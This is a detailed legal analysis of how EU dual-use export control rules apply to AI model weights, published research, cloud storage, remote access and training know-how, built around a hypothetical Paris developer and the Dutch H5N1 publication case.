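The model could easily retain a 300-page manual, particularly if the manual appeared many times in the training data. The manual is about one megabyte of text, roughly a millionth of the size of the weights, which take up 800 gigabytes. The training text as a whole takes up about 60 terabytes. The weights are only about 1.3% of that size, so the model must lose most of the text even with heavy compression.

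Other objections are stronger. A recipient may have to type in half the manual to get the other half, in which case someone without the manual could extract little from the weights. The model may also get details wrong. If it gives one wrong temperature out of forty in a production process, and the recipient cannot tell which one, the output may not be enough to reach the controlled performance. Finally, the company may not know that the manual was in its 15 trillion tokens of training data. The weights contain the same information either way, but not knowing makes it hard for an exporter to comply and for an authority to prove an offence.

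A model that was not trained on the manual may still derive the same controlled process from textbooks. It makes sense to treat such derivations as output that nobody has produced yet, although one could argue that the weights still contain the technology because the recipient ends up with the same instructions. Ordinary simulation software also produces design values that would be listed technology if someone wrote them down, and Annex I controls that software only where an entry describes it or someone specially designed it for a listed item.

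The argument is convincing for the narrow group of models that reliably reproduce a particular controlled document, in enough detail to meet the "required" test, from prompts that a recipient could plausibly write. It is weak for a general model that might contain a stray page of such a document. Accepting it more widely would also have severe consequences, because a single page would put the whole model under control.

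The company can reduce the risk by keeping customers' controlled documents out of the general training data. If a customer wants a model that can answer questions about its listed products, the company can train a separate adapter on those documents and treat the adapter as controlled. Before any export, it can prompt the model about known controlled documents and compare the answers with the originals. If it finds no matches, it can show an authority that it checked, although this would not prove that the model contains no controlled information.

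### Models made for weapons

Annex I does not cover models built for military equipment, and refers exporters of goods designed or modified for military use to the EU's Common Military List and to national military lists. SIPRI notes that the corresponding Wassenaar list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). The EU list uses the same numbers. ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for listed military equipment, certain command and intelligence software for military use, and software for offensive military cyber operations. It also covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment, so a model that turns a commercial drone into a guided weapon could fall under it. A general model does not become a military item just because a soldier uses it to write reports, but a version fine-tuned to select targets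 probably would. In France, the developer of that version would need a licence for war material, under a different procedure from the SBDU's.

### Results for the Paris company

The results for the general model are the same whether its weights count as software or technology, except under 4E001.c, where the answer is less clear if they count as technology.

| Entry | Object controlled | Result for the Paris company |
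|---|---|---|
| 3A001.a.9, 4A004 | Neural network chips; neural computers | Not met: both are hardware |
| 4A003, 3A501, 4A507 | Powerful computers; advanced chips and computers containing them | Weights not met; check any server shipped with them |
| 3E001, 3E002, 3E505 | Know-how for making chips | Training know-how not met |
| 3D006, 3D507 | Certain chip-design software; software that extracts chip layouts | Not met; a model trained for either task might be |
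| 4D004 | Software that generates or directs intrusion software | General model not met; fine-tuned copy probably met |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | General weights probably not met; a training set of attacks may be |
| 5A004, 5D002, 5E002 | Cryptanalysis; related software and technology | Weights probably not met; check encryption in the inference package under 5A002 and 5D002 |
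| 5A001.j, 5D001.e | Internet surveillance systems; police analysis software | Not met |
| 0D001, 0E001 | Software and technology for nuclear goods | Not met; a model for centrifuge design probably would be |
| 2D352, 1E001 | Software for DNA synthesis machines; technology for listed materials, including pathogens and toxins | Not met |
| 9D103, 1D103 | Missile design software; software for analysing radar reflection and similar signatures | Not met |
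| 6D003, 1E002.g | Sonar software that detects divers; libraries for detectors | Not met |
| Any E entry | Controlled technical data that the model can reproduce | Not met unless tests show reliable, detailed reproduction |
| ML21, ML22 (military list) | Military software and technology | Not met; a version fine-tuned for weapons probably would be |

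## Deciding whether published weights and research are exempt

Annex I exempts some software and technology that would otherwise need a licence, mostly because it is already public or comes from basic research. The Paris company's general model does not fit any entry, so it does not need an exemption. A specialised model that fits an entry, such as the copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers, might need one. If the EU adopted an entry for weights, the exemptions would matter to every large developer.

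The general notes at the front of Annex I contain four such exemptions. The wording here comes from the European Commission's November 2025 text.

| Exemption | Core wording | Software | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the public domain | "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination"; copyright does not count as a restriction | Categories 1 to 9 | All categories |
| Basic scientific research | Work done mainly "to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts", without a specific practical aim | No | All categories |
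| Patent applications | "the minimum necessary information for patent applications" | No | Categories 1 to 9 |
| Generally available software | Sold from stock at retail "without restriction", for users to install "without further substantial support by the supplier" | Categories 1 to 9, except information security | No |

Software in the nuclear category stays controlled even when it is in the public domain. When a developer publishes a model for designing centrifuge rotors, its weights are exempt if they count as technology, but not if they count as software. Codebreaking software, by contrast, becomes exempt on publication.

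The patent and retail exemptions will rarely apply to weights. A patent application has to describe an invention, which almost never requires an 800-gigabyte file. The retail exemption could cover a small model sold as a phone app, but not one that needs a server room and a week of an engineer's time.

### Open weights with conditions attached

Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, or make users accept terms before downloading. The European Commission's 2021 guidance for research organisations interprets "without restrictions" as referring to who can get access. A fee or registration form is acceptable as long as everyone may pay or register. If the owner decides on each request individually, the material is not in the public domain.

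A model stays in the public domain if users only have to click through a form to download it, but not if an employee reviews the form before releasing the file. Automatically refusing visitors from some countries probably also takes the model out of the public domain, because not everyone may register.

Licence terms are harder to judge. A ban on using the model for weapons restricts use, not dissemination, so the exemption should still apply. A ban on passing the weights on is plainly a restriction on "further dissemination". The developer could argue that this is only a copyright restriction, which the exemption allows, but it is not clear that copyright protects weights, and without copyright the ban is just a contract term. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption should allow redistribution.

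### The first upload

The exemption covers only what was already public before the release, so weights that a developer is about to publish do not qualify. Under the European Commission's guidance, an intention to publish is not enough, and releasing listed software or technology without a licence could itself break the law.

If someone publishes listed information without a licence, the guidance does not hold a researcher who later reuses it responsible for the violation. By the same reasoning, if a thief posted the company's fine-tuned copy on an open website, other people could probably export that copy freely.

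### The H5N1 case

A Dutch dispute over bird flu research tested these exemptions in court. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. The team had genetically engineered the virus and repeatedly infected the animals with it (Enemark, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, 2017). The team wanted to publish its method in the American journal *Science*.

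A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiment. In March 2012 it changed its mind and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's revised paper. Even that review needed export licences from both governments so that foreign experts could read the drafts, according to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). The experts saw only paper copies and had to return them.

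The Dutch government then required a licence for the publication itself. It told parliament in a letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that the manuscript contained detailed information on developing or producing a listed pathogen, so Fouchier needed a licence before offering it to *Science*. But the journal had already passed a draft to US officials the previous October. The government saw a licence as the only instrument available, according to slides from a 2015 Geneva meeting published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. In a later letter, the government acknowledged that it had no policy for handling dual-use research at any stage, from funding to publication.

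Fouchier at first vowed never to apply for an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Exporting without one carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, about seven weeks after *Nature* published a similar study by another team. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes this gap to the licence requirement. But Fouchier had the licence before the *Nature* paper came out, so the requirement cannot explain the whole gap.

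Erasmus challenged the requirement anyway, and the District Court in Haarlem ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. Both sides accepted that Annex I listed the virus and the related technology, so the dispute was about the exemptions. The fullest account of the arguments is by Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*:

- **Public domain.** Fouchier argued that his team had only applied published methods to known mutations. The court answered that the team's own steps and choices had led to entirely new results.
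- **Basic research.** Fouchier argued that he wanted to understand how flu viruses become airborne. The court held that showing how to make a strain transmissible between mammals was a practical goal.
- **Uneven enforcement.** Fouchier argued that no other Member State would ask for a licence. The court dismissed this as hypothetical.

The court read the exemptions narrowly because the EU rules were mainly meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It accepted that licensing could delay science, but gave priority to security. It also held that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

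The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied. Enemark dates the judgment to 18 June, while Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) dates it to 15 July. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so he had suffered no damage apart from legal fees and had nothing to gain from winning. The government therefore should not have considered his objection, and the district court should not have heard the case.

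### What the case means for weights

The Haarlem judgment was annulled, so nobody can rely on it as a precedent. Its reasoning still suggests how a court might treat a developer who argues that weights are public because they were produced with a published training method and public data. The weights did not exist before the training run, just as Fouchier's results did not exist before his experiments. On the Haarlem court's approach, the weights would become public only when the developer released them.

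The basic-research argument would be even weaker for most models. The Paris company, for example, trains its model to sell a service, which is a practical aim. A university group might train a small network purely to study how learning works. Its weights could qualify for the exemption, but only if they count as technology.

The case does not help decide whether weights are listed, because the parties agreed that the virus was listed. It also left open who the end user of a publication is. Charatsis points out that an author cannot exclude readers in particular countries, so a licensing official has no recipient to assess. Officials have the same problem with weights that anyone can download.

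The European Society for Virology also found it unclear whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without a licence. Publishing weights on a European website would probably still count as export, because the definition includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU.

### The 2021 guidance on publishing research

The European Commission's guidance is much like the Haarlem court's ruling. Academic freedom and a funder's open-access rules do not exempt researchers from checking a paper or data set before release. The guidance suggests two indicators of whether research is basic. The first is its "technology readiness level", on a scale from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a proven system. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, levels 3 and 4 need case-by-case assessment, and higher levels do not qualify. The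 second is industry funding, which suggests that research is not basic, especially if the sponsor may review results before publication or ask for exclusive use of them.

In one worked example, an author wants to publish an article containing listed technology for signal analysers in an American journal. An EU general authorisation covers exports of that technology to the United States, but he cannot use it because he knows the journal will make the article available worldwide. He should ask his authority whether he can change, omit or restrict access to the controlled passages. If he cannot, he should apply for an individual licence.

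Omitting passages works for papers because usually only a few passages contain controlled technology. Similarly, a developer could publish a model's evaluation results and leave out the training set of worked attacks. For weights, the nearest equivalent is to publish the general weights file and withhold a separate adapter.

If the publisher is outside the EU, the last person inside the EU who decides on the transmission has to apply for the licence. For an upload to an American hosting site, that would normally be the developer.

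### Whether the exemptions limit the end-use controls

The exemptions probably do not limit the Regulation's end-use controls on unlisted items. The European Commission states in its guidance that the exemptions apply only to listed items. The exemptions are also part of Annex I, whereas the end-use controls are in separate articles. Article 8, on technical assistance, has its own exemption for public-domain information and basic research. Article 4, on exports of unlisted items for weapons and certain military uses, has none, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend one.

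The General Technology Note is a weak basis for exempting published weights from Article 4, because it opens with an instruction to read it together with the technology entries in the list. Some evidence does favour an exemption. The note states that "controls on 'technology' transfers do not apply" to public-domain information, without limiting this to controls under Annex I, and SIPRI similarly describes such information as "generally exempt from controls". It would also be odd to require a licence for emailing a file that the recipient can download from a public website. Even so, an exporter who knows that a buyer is working on nerve agents should not assume that sending open weights is exempt.

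### Posting the Paris model on an American site

The Paris company needs no licence under Annex I to post its general weights on a public site hosted in the United States, but it still has to check the end-use controls, any national list and the encryption in its inference package. Encryption libraries that are already public are exempt, but the company's own new code may not be.

The copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers is different because it probably meets entry 4D004. The company should get a licence before uploading it, even to a private folder on the American site, because the file is not public while it is there. A general authorisation for the United States would not cover a worldwide release, for the same reason as in the journal example. The application would have to name the public as the end user, and an official could well refuse it.

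If the company got a licence and published the copy, it could send the same file to a customer in Brazil under the public-domain exemption. A retrained version would be a new file and need its own check. Deleting the upload a week later would probably not end the exemption for the original, because the definition covers material that someone "has made available", and other people would still have copies.

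### Whether to control publication at all

One view is that weights cannot practically be controlled after publication. Once thousands of people have the file, a licence requirement burdens honest exporters but does not stop a weapons programme from downloading a copy. The United States similarly excluded published weights from its January 2025 control entry for model weights.

The opposite view is that publication needs control more than any other export. The European Commission's guidance describes exported technology as almost impossible to recover. Officials can check the buyer before granting an ordinary licence, but anyone can download openly published weights, including buyers the officials would have refused. If publication needed no licence, a developer that was refused permission to sell a file to one customer could still release it to everyone.

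For listed items, the guidance requires a licence before the first release and exempts the item afterwards. The main disagreement is over when officials should refuse that licence. Fouchier argued that people with bad intentions did not need his paper, because others had already published the methods. Enemark answers that a paper gathers scattered information and reduces the time and skill its readers need. That answer is stronger for weights, because a reader of Fouchier's paper still had to do difficult laboratory work, while someone who downloads weights has a working model. But a refusal achieves little if equally capable weights are already public, and it keeps the model from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

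Enemark thinks governments can currently only refuse publication or allow it in full, so he proposes a permit to send sensitive findings only to named recipients. That seems too pessimistic, since the Regulation already provides for licences that cover specified end users. The Paris company could apply for one to send its fine-tuned copy to, say, 20 security laboratories. The copy would not be in the public domain, so the laboratories could not rely on that exemption to export it from the EU. But if even one laboratory leaked the file, anyone could get it.

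## Deciding whether a transfer of weights is an export

Annex I requires a licence only for exports, so a developer has to know which ways of sharing a model count as exports. For now, this matters mainly for the Paris company's copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers and for the end-use controls, which also apply only to exports. It would also matter for the company's general weights if the EU listed them.

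### What counts as an export

Article 2 of the Regulation defines export in four parts. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces the adopted text under the number of the original proposal. Three of the parts are customs procedures for goods. The fourth covers files and speech, and includes:

- sending software or technology electronically "to a destination outside the customs territory of the Union"
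- making it available in electronic form to people or companies outside that territory
- describing technology over the telephone or a similar voice connection

Whether an act is an export depends on where the file goes if the weights are sent, and on where the people with access are if the weights are made available. The Paris company can therefore export weights by giving someone in Seoul access to a server in Paris, even if the file stays on that server. It can also export them by copying them to its own server in Seoul, even if nobody else receives them.

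Switzerland, Norway and Great Britain are outside the EU customs territory, and so are some territories of Member States. For example, Réunion and New Caledonia are both French, but sending a file from Paris to New Caledonia is an export, while sending it to Réunion is not.

### Who the exporter is

For goods, the exporter is normally the person who holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to decide on the shipment. For electronic transfers, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit the software or technology or to make it available, so owning the weights or the server does not by itself make someone the exporter.

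BAFA's *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)* (2024), a leaflet on intangible technology transfer, applies this test to cloud computing. The exporter is whoever controls and initiates the transfer, usually the cloud customer. The provider becomes the exporter if the customer really does not know that its data is moving or where the servers are. BAFA adds that customers can at least ask their provider where the data goes, so a developer that never asked could not easily claim ignorance.

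Suppose a Californian parent owns the Paris company, which stores its weights with an Irish cloud provider. The exporter then depends on who does what:

- **The Paris managers order a copy sent to Tokyo.** The Paris company is the exporter, although the provider's machines do the copying.
- **The provider moves a backup from Dublin to Virginia without telling anyone.** On BAFA's approach, the provider is the exporter.
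- **The parent logs in from California and downloads the weights.** The parent decided on the download, but the Paris company had already made the weights available by giving it access. On BAFA's approach, that earlier step was an export by the Paris company.

An exporter with no establishment in the EU applies to the authority of the Member State where the item is located. But under Article 2, if the contract gives a party outside the EU the right to dispose of the item, the party inside the EU counts as the exporter. It is unclear whether a storage contract is "the contract on which the export is based". If it is, the Irish provider could need a licence for a customer's file that it cannot read. The rule makes more sense for a sale, where the EU seller knows what it is selling.

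Where copies are stored also affects the procedure. If the Paris company applies for an individual licence to send controlled weights to India and stores them in Finland, the French authority must consult the Finnish one. Finland normally has 10 working days to object, and an objection binds France. A developer that stores copies in data centres in five Member States could trigger several consultations for one file.

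### The main kinds of transfer

The last column assumes that the weights are controlled.

| Transfer | What is sent | Who receives it | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a data centre abroad | The whole file | The company itself or a hosting provider | Yes |
| Encrypted storage on a foreign cloud | An unreadable file, without the key | The cloud provider | Yes, according to BAFA; German industry has argued against this |
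| Remote access for a colleague abroad | Possibly nothing | The colleague | Yes, as soon as the colleague has access |
| Queries from customers abroad | Answers, but no weights | The customers | Unclear; BAFA's approach suggests that it can be |
| Carrying a drive out of the EU | The whole file | Possibly nobody except the traveller | Yes |
| Sending weights to another Member State | The whole file | A recipient inside the EU | No, but a few items need a transfer licence |

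### Data centres and encrypted storage

Copying controlled weights to a data centre in Norway is an export even if only the Paris company can open them there. BAFA compares this to posting a sealed parcel abroad for storage. Each later save of controlled material to the same server is another export. If the Paris company trained a controlled model at home for 104 days and sent a backup to Norway every six hours, it would make 416 exports. One licence can usually cover the first copy and the later saves.

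BAFA applies the same export and licensing rules to encrypted transfers as to unencrypted ones, though it accepts that encryption may help a company show that it has good internal controls. Four years earlier, the German aerospace industry association BDLI (2020) had called for encrypted transfer or storage to become an export only when third parties got access. In return, companies would encrypt their data, restrict access by role, run a compliance programme and keep military data on servers at fixed locations.

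The Regulation covers any transmission to a destination outside the EU and has no exception for encrypted files. Industry argues that sending the decryption key should count as the export instead. This is reasonable for backups, because encrypted weights are useless without the key. But leaving encrypted transfers uncontrolled carries a security risk, since someone could copy the file and wait for the key to leak.

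An exception for encryption would also do little to help a developer that wants to run its model abroad. The chips need decrypted weights, so the key, or hardware that can use it, must be abroad too. The exception would cover an encrypted backup stored in Norway, but probably not a Norwegian data centre that runs the model for customers.

To ease the burden of cloud transfers, recital 11 of the Regulation calls for general or global licences, or "harmonised interpretations", for transmissions such as those to a cloud. The reference to licences suggests that uploads to a foreign cloud are exports, since they would not otherwise need a licence. A harmonised interpretation could exclude some uploads, but officials were still discussing electronic transfers in 2024.

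BAFA's leaflet is not legally binding even in Germany, and the Paris company falls under the French authority, the SBDU. The company should ask the SBDU before relying on BAFA's view or the industry's.

### Remote access for colleagues

Under BAFA's test, a company makes technology available when access from outside the EU is technically possible and the company has deliberately created that possibility, so that it can no longer control or prevent later access. For example, if an engineer at a subsidiary in Bangalore gets permission to read the folder with the controlled weights, the export takes place even if she never opens the folder or downloads anything.

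BAFA applies the same test to IT staff. Giving an administrator abroad unrestricted access to the whole network is an export of the controlled files on it. There is usually no export if the administrator is not supposed to read those files, effective safeguards restrict access, and the network holds so little controlled material that the administrator is very unlikely to come across it. A model developer might struggle to meet the last condition, because its weights may be the largest and most important files on the network.

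The requirement that access be given deliberately also matters when weights are stolen. If a hacker in another country copies the weights, the company has not made them available in BAFA's sense. If an employee steals them and sends them abroad, the employee is the exporter, because the employee decided to transmit them.

### Customers who query the model

BAFA's guidance on software as a service suggests that the company may be exporting its model to customers of the online service, even though they never receive the weights. According to the guidance, giving foreign users access to listed software can be an export even if they cannot download it, because someone who can use the software at any time is in practically the same position as someone who possesses it. BAFA excludes only software that does nothing except encrypt the connection between the service and its user.

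If weights were listed as software, this reasoning could turn every foreign customer account into an export. But a customer who can only query the Paris model cannot inspect the weights, remove the safety training, run the model in secret or pass on a copy, as someone with the file could. The company can refuse particular questions and close the account the next day. The reasoning also fits badly with BAFA's own general test, which depends on whether the provider has given up control over later access.

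The argument that query access is an export is weaker still if weights count as technology. Access to technology normally means access to the information itself, and a customer who queries a model cannot read its weights. Whether weights are software or technology is unsettled, and the answer could determine whether a developer needs export licences for its online customers. Any future entry for weights should therefore state whether it covers query access.

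Some accounts let customers do more than query the model. If a foreign customer can download the weights, the company has made them available in the ordinary sense. If the customer can fine-tune a copy that stays on the company's servers, this is closer to software as a service, although the customer has more control over what the model can do.

### Controlled technology in answers and prompts

A model's answer can contain listed technology even if the model itself is unlisted. Suppose a customer in Brazil asks the general Paris model how to manufacture a listed converter, and the model produces a complete, working process that nobody has published. The company's server has then sent specific technical information out of the EU. Under the wording of Article 2, that looks like an export of the process, and the company could need a licence for it today.

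BAFA views results that users obtain with online software somewhat differently, suggesting that sending them may be technical assistance. This classification matters because exports of listed technology always need a licence, whereas technical assistance needs one under Article 8 only in connection with certain weapons-related or military uses.

"Export" seems the better label for the Brazilian answer. Elsewhere in the leaflet, BAFA reserves technical assistance for knowledge that people carry in their heads and treats written technology sent by email as an export. A model's answer is much more like the email. BAFA's main example also involves software on a server outside the EU, so the results never leave EU territory, whereas the Paris company's answer does.

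It is harder to say who decided to send the answer. BAFA would decide case by case who was mainly responsible for releasing the results: the service provider, the person who uploaded the software or the user who supplied the data. The Brazilian customer chose the question, but the Paris company built the service, set it to reply automatically and can filter what it sends. The company is also the only plausible exporter inside the EU. Its best defence would be that it did not know what the answer contained, although the content it sent would be the same either way.

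Few answers should raise the problem, because most repeat published information or are too general to meet the "required" test. The risk is greater for a model that can work out unpublished industrial processes.

Sending a prompt can also be an export. If an engineer in Lyon pastes a controlled design into a chatbot that runs on a server in the United States, the design leaves the EU. BAFA then treats the user or the owner of the data as the exporter, whether or not a copy stays on the server. This applies today to any company with listed technology, even if it has never developed a model.

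### Drives and laptops

Taking a drive with controlled weights from the EU to Switzerland is an export, even if the traveller keeps it in a bag and brings it home the next day. If a Paris company sends an employee there with the drive, the company is normally the exporter. The traveller is the exporter only where the other definitions of exporter do not apply, for example when someone takes a private copy on holiday.

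When an employee takes a laptop outside the EU, the trip can involve two exports. Controlled files stored on the laptop leave the EU, and the employee may be able to open others on the company's network from abroad. BAFA counts the ability to open those files as making them available, even if the employee never logs in. German companies can apply for a collective licence for mobile working, which covers many trips. They have to name the countries, describe their procedures and security measures, and make sure that only the intended person can reach the files.

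Emails and other messages often pass through foreign networks on their way to a recipient in the EU. BAFA does not count this as an export unless the message is stored permanently outside the EU. The same should hold for weights that travel from Paris to Helsinki through a router in London.

### Transfers inside the EU

Sending weights from Paris to Madrid is not an export, because dual-use items generally move freely within the customs territory. Article 11 requires a licence for such transfers only if the item is in Annex IV, a shorter list of especially sensitive items. Annex IV has long included some codebreaking items, so the developer of a neural network that recovers secret keys should check that list before sending the weights anywhere else within the EU. A new entry for weights in Annex I would not by itself put them in Annex IV.

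A Member State may also require a licence for other items on their way out of the EU. Suppose the Paris company sends its fine-tuned copy to a partner in Lisbon and knows that the partner will forward it to Brazil. France could require a licence for the first step if all of these conditions are met:

1. The company or the authority knows at the time of the transfer that the final destination is outside the EU.
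2. A direct export from France to Brazil would need a licence, and no general or global licence covers it.
3. Nobody will process the item in Portugal first.

The third condition comes from customs law and is hard to apply to files. A partner that only renames the weights has not processed them, but one that trains them further for a month probably has. If the result is a listed item, the partner would still need its own licence to export it to Brazil.

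For transfers of Annex I items within the EU, contracts, invoices and similar documents must state that the items are subject to control if they leave the EU. The company in Lisbon therefore learns from these documents that it may need a licence to export the file, even though it received the file without one.

An export licence from one Member State is valid throughout the EU, and according to the European Commission, the holder can export the item from anywhere in the EU customs territory. A company in Paris could therefore use a French licence to export weights from a server in Finland.

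### Weights from outside the EU

The definition of export depends on where the item is, not on who owns it. If weights were controlled and a US developer kept a copy in Frankfurt, sending that copy out of the EU would be an export, even to the developer's own servers in California. The developer would rarely need to send it, though, because it would still have the original in California and could delete the Frankfurt copy without exporting anything. The control would matter more for weights that a US company trains or fine-tunes in the EU, because the only copy may be there.

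A transfer of weights is an export under EU law only if the weights leave the EU. A US developer that sells its model from California to a customer in India is therefore not exporting it under EU law, even if the developer has large offices in Paris.

A European developer could also use this limit. If the Paris company rents chips in Norway and trains its next model there, the training code and data leave the EU, but the weights are created on the Norwegian servers. Selling them from there to India would not be an export from the EU, provided the company never brings a copy back to the EU and sends that one. Similarly, BAFA says that giving access from Germany to technology on a foreign server is not an export if the technology came there from another non-EU country. If the technology originally came from Germany, giving people outside the EU access to it is an export, even though it is already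 abroad.

Other rules still apply to the Norwegian model. Arranging its sale to India could count as brokering, and engineers who direct the training from Paris may be providing technical assistance. But unless national law goes further, the EU's brokering control covers only listed items in connection with the weapons-related and military uses in Article 4. An entry that covered only weights would therefore give developers a strong reason to train abroad.

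### How US rules differ

The US Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for dual-use items, still apply after an item leaves the country. A company may need a US licence to send a controlled American item from one foreign country to another, which the rules call a re-export. The US rules also cover some foreign products that contain US components or are made with US technology. The EU Regulation uses "re-export" more narrowly, for a customs procedure in which foreign goods leave the EU again. If a Canadian customer received controlled weights from Paris and forwarded them to India, the Regulation would not require a new licence for the second transfer. The French authority would have to address the risk of forwarding beforehand, for example through the end-use statement that normally accompanies an individual licence.

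US rules are more lenient on encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including Russia. BDLI wanted a similar rule in Germany. A company with offices in Paris and San Francisco could need a licence for an encrypted backup that leaves France but not for the same backup leaving the United States.

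The two systems also differ on disclosure within their own territory. In the United States, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens on US soil, unless the person is a permanent resident. The EU definition of export has no such rule, and where the separate rules on technical assistance apply, BAFA looks at where a person lives rather than at their nationality. A Chinese engineer who has settled in Paris can therefore work on controlled weights there without causing an export, but the company needs a licence if she can open them while visiting Shanghai.

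## Judging training know-how passed on by people

An engineer at the Paris company can help a foreign laboratory train a model without sending it any files. Under EU law, her help may be an export of technology, subject to the same rules as emailing a document, or it may be technical assistance under Article 8 of the Regulation. Article 8 covers much less, so whether she needs a licence often depends on which category applies.

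### Telling an export from technical assistance

The European Union defines technical assistance as any technical support or other technical service, from repairs and testing to advice and training, whether in person, by phone or online. Its definition of export also includes describing technology "over a voice transmission medium", so a phone call that describes technology can fit both definitions.

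BAFA's leaflet *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)* limits technical assistance to knowledge in people's heads. Under this test, an engineer who reads a written training recipe aloud over the phone is exporting it. If she explains it from memory, or works on the customer's machines herself, she is providing technical assistance. A single trip can involve both, for example if she brings a manual and then answers questions about it.

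BAFA's test is easy to apply but fits the EU definition of export poorly. That definition only requires someone to describe technology over a voice medium, which an engineer can do without notes. The European Commission does not settle the point in its 2021 guidance. It writes only that instructing a colleague at a research institute outside the EU can be technical assistance.

| | Export of technology | Technical assistance |
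|---|---|---|
| Clear example | Emailing a training recipe | Explaining the recipe in person, from memory |
| Know-how for a listed item | Listed technology needs a licence whatever its use | Needs a licence only in connection with a use in Article 4 |
| Know-how for an unlisted item | Article 4 can apply in every Member State | Article 8 applies only if the state has extended it |
| Recipient in one of ten partner countries, such as Japan or the United States | Listed technology needs a licence, though a general authorisation may cover it | Exempt from Article 8 |

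### When Article 8 applies

A person or company is a provider of technical assistance in any of these situations:

- They give help from the EU into a country outside it.
- They live or have their base in the EU and give help while in a country outside it.
- They live or have their base in the EU and help someone who lives outside it but is visiting.

The help must also relate to an item in Annex I that is or may be intended for a use in Article 4, such as weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. As under Article 4, providers need a licence if the authority has informed them of this, and must notify the authority if they already know that the item is intended for such a use.

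BAFA does not expect providers to investigate their customers, but they may not ignore obvious signs. It also treats what employees know as known to their company. If a sales manager has read that a customer builds missiles, the company cannot claim ignorance on the grounds that its engineer did not know this.

Article 8 rarely applies to AI training because Annex I does not list models. If the Paris company taught a foreign weapons laboratory to train a model of 400 billion parameters, the basic form of Article 8 would not apply, even if the company knew the purpose. Sanctions or criminal law might still forbid the teaching. But the company's copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers probably meets entry 4D004, so helping a foreign military programme use that copy could fall under Article 8.

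Article 8 might also apply because of the computing hardware. Annex I lists some advanced chips, and Article 8 covers assistance "related to" listed items, which sounds broader than the "required" test for technology. Suppose a laboratory outside the EU uses 10,000 listed chips to design missiles for nuclear warheads, and the Paris engineer rewrites its training code so that a run takes 69 days instead of 104. She is helping the laboratory use listed items for a purpose in Article 4, even though the model is not listed.

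The broader reading fits the wording of Article 8 better, because the article refers to assistance related to listed items, not to listed technology. The best counterargument is the European Commission's statement that technical assistance must be specific enough to meet the technology thresholds in Annex I. The engineer's code would fail that test because it does not give the chips their listed performance.

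### States that cover unlisted items

Article 8(4) lets a Member State extend the licence requirement to unlisted items when its authority has informed the provider of a use listed in Article 4. Article 8(5) lets a Member State require a licence earlier, when the provider has grounds for suspecting such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) records what each state had reported by 8 May 2026.

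| State or region | After the authority informs the provider | If the provider suspects a use in Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, Flemish Region of Belgium | Licence | Licence |
| Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Sweden | Licence | Notification, after which the authority may require a licence |
| Netherlands | Reports its own ban on assistance for weapons of mass destruction and missiles that deliver them | No measure reported |
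| France, Germany, 18 other states and the rest of Belgium | No measure reported | No measure reported |

The Dutch ban applies even when no listed item is involved, so it could cover help with training a model for a nerve-agent programme. It does not extend to ordinary military uses.

A state that reports no measure under Article 8 may still have rules of its own. In Germany, sections 49 to 53 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance (AWV) apply where Article 8 does not. They concern weapons of mass destruction, military uses in embargoed countries, civil nuclear plants in nine countries and certain surveillance items. Two details in BAFA's leaflet matter for AI developers:

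- **Talking and writing.** For help given abroad with weapons of mass destruction or military uses, the German rules exempt unlisted technology only if the provider passes it on orally. An engineer who talks a foreign weapons laboratory through a training run is outside these rules, but one who writes source code there may not be. The advice could still be a crime, because a separate German law bans promoting nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
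- **Intrusion software.** The surveillance items include 4D004 and 4E001.c. Helping someone in most non-EU countries develop or operate such an item is a sensitive use in itself, without any link to weapons. A German engineer who goes to Brazil to help a customer run the fine-tuned copy would have to notify BAFA first. Her French colleague would have no such duty under Article 8 if the customer had no weapons-related or military purpose.

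Like France, Austria reports no measure under Article 8(4) or 8(5). But its foreign trade act, as it stood in August 2020, required a licence for assistance connected with certain end uses, according to JUSLINE's *§ 23 AußWG 2011 Genehmigungspflichten* (2011). The Paris company should therefore ask the SBDU about French rules before it treats France's report of no such measure as permission.

### Advising a foreign laboratory by video

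Suppose the Paris engineer joins a video call with a laboratory in Brazil, shows slides about the company's data mixture, and describes its failed training runs from memory. Showing the slides is an export, and her explanation could be an export or technical assistance. If the laboratory is building a chatbot for banks, she needs no licence either way, because the know-how is unlisted and the use is harmless.

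If she knows that the laboratory wants a model for designing nerve agents, the company must notify the SBDU before she shows the slides, because Article 4 applies to exports of unlisted technology. Article 4 also applies to her explanation if the explanation is an export. If it is technical assistance, Article 8 does not apply, since France has reported no extension. The explanation fits the wording of the export definition better, so the company should notify the SBDU about the whole call. If she made the call from Budapest or Antwerp, she would need a licence as soon as she had grounds for suspicion, even if her explanation was only assistance.

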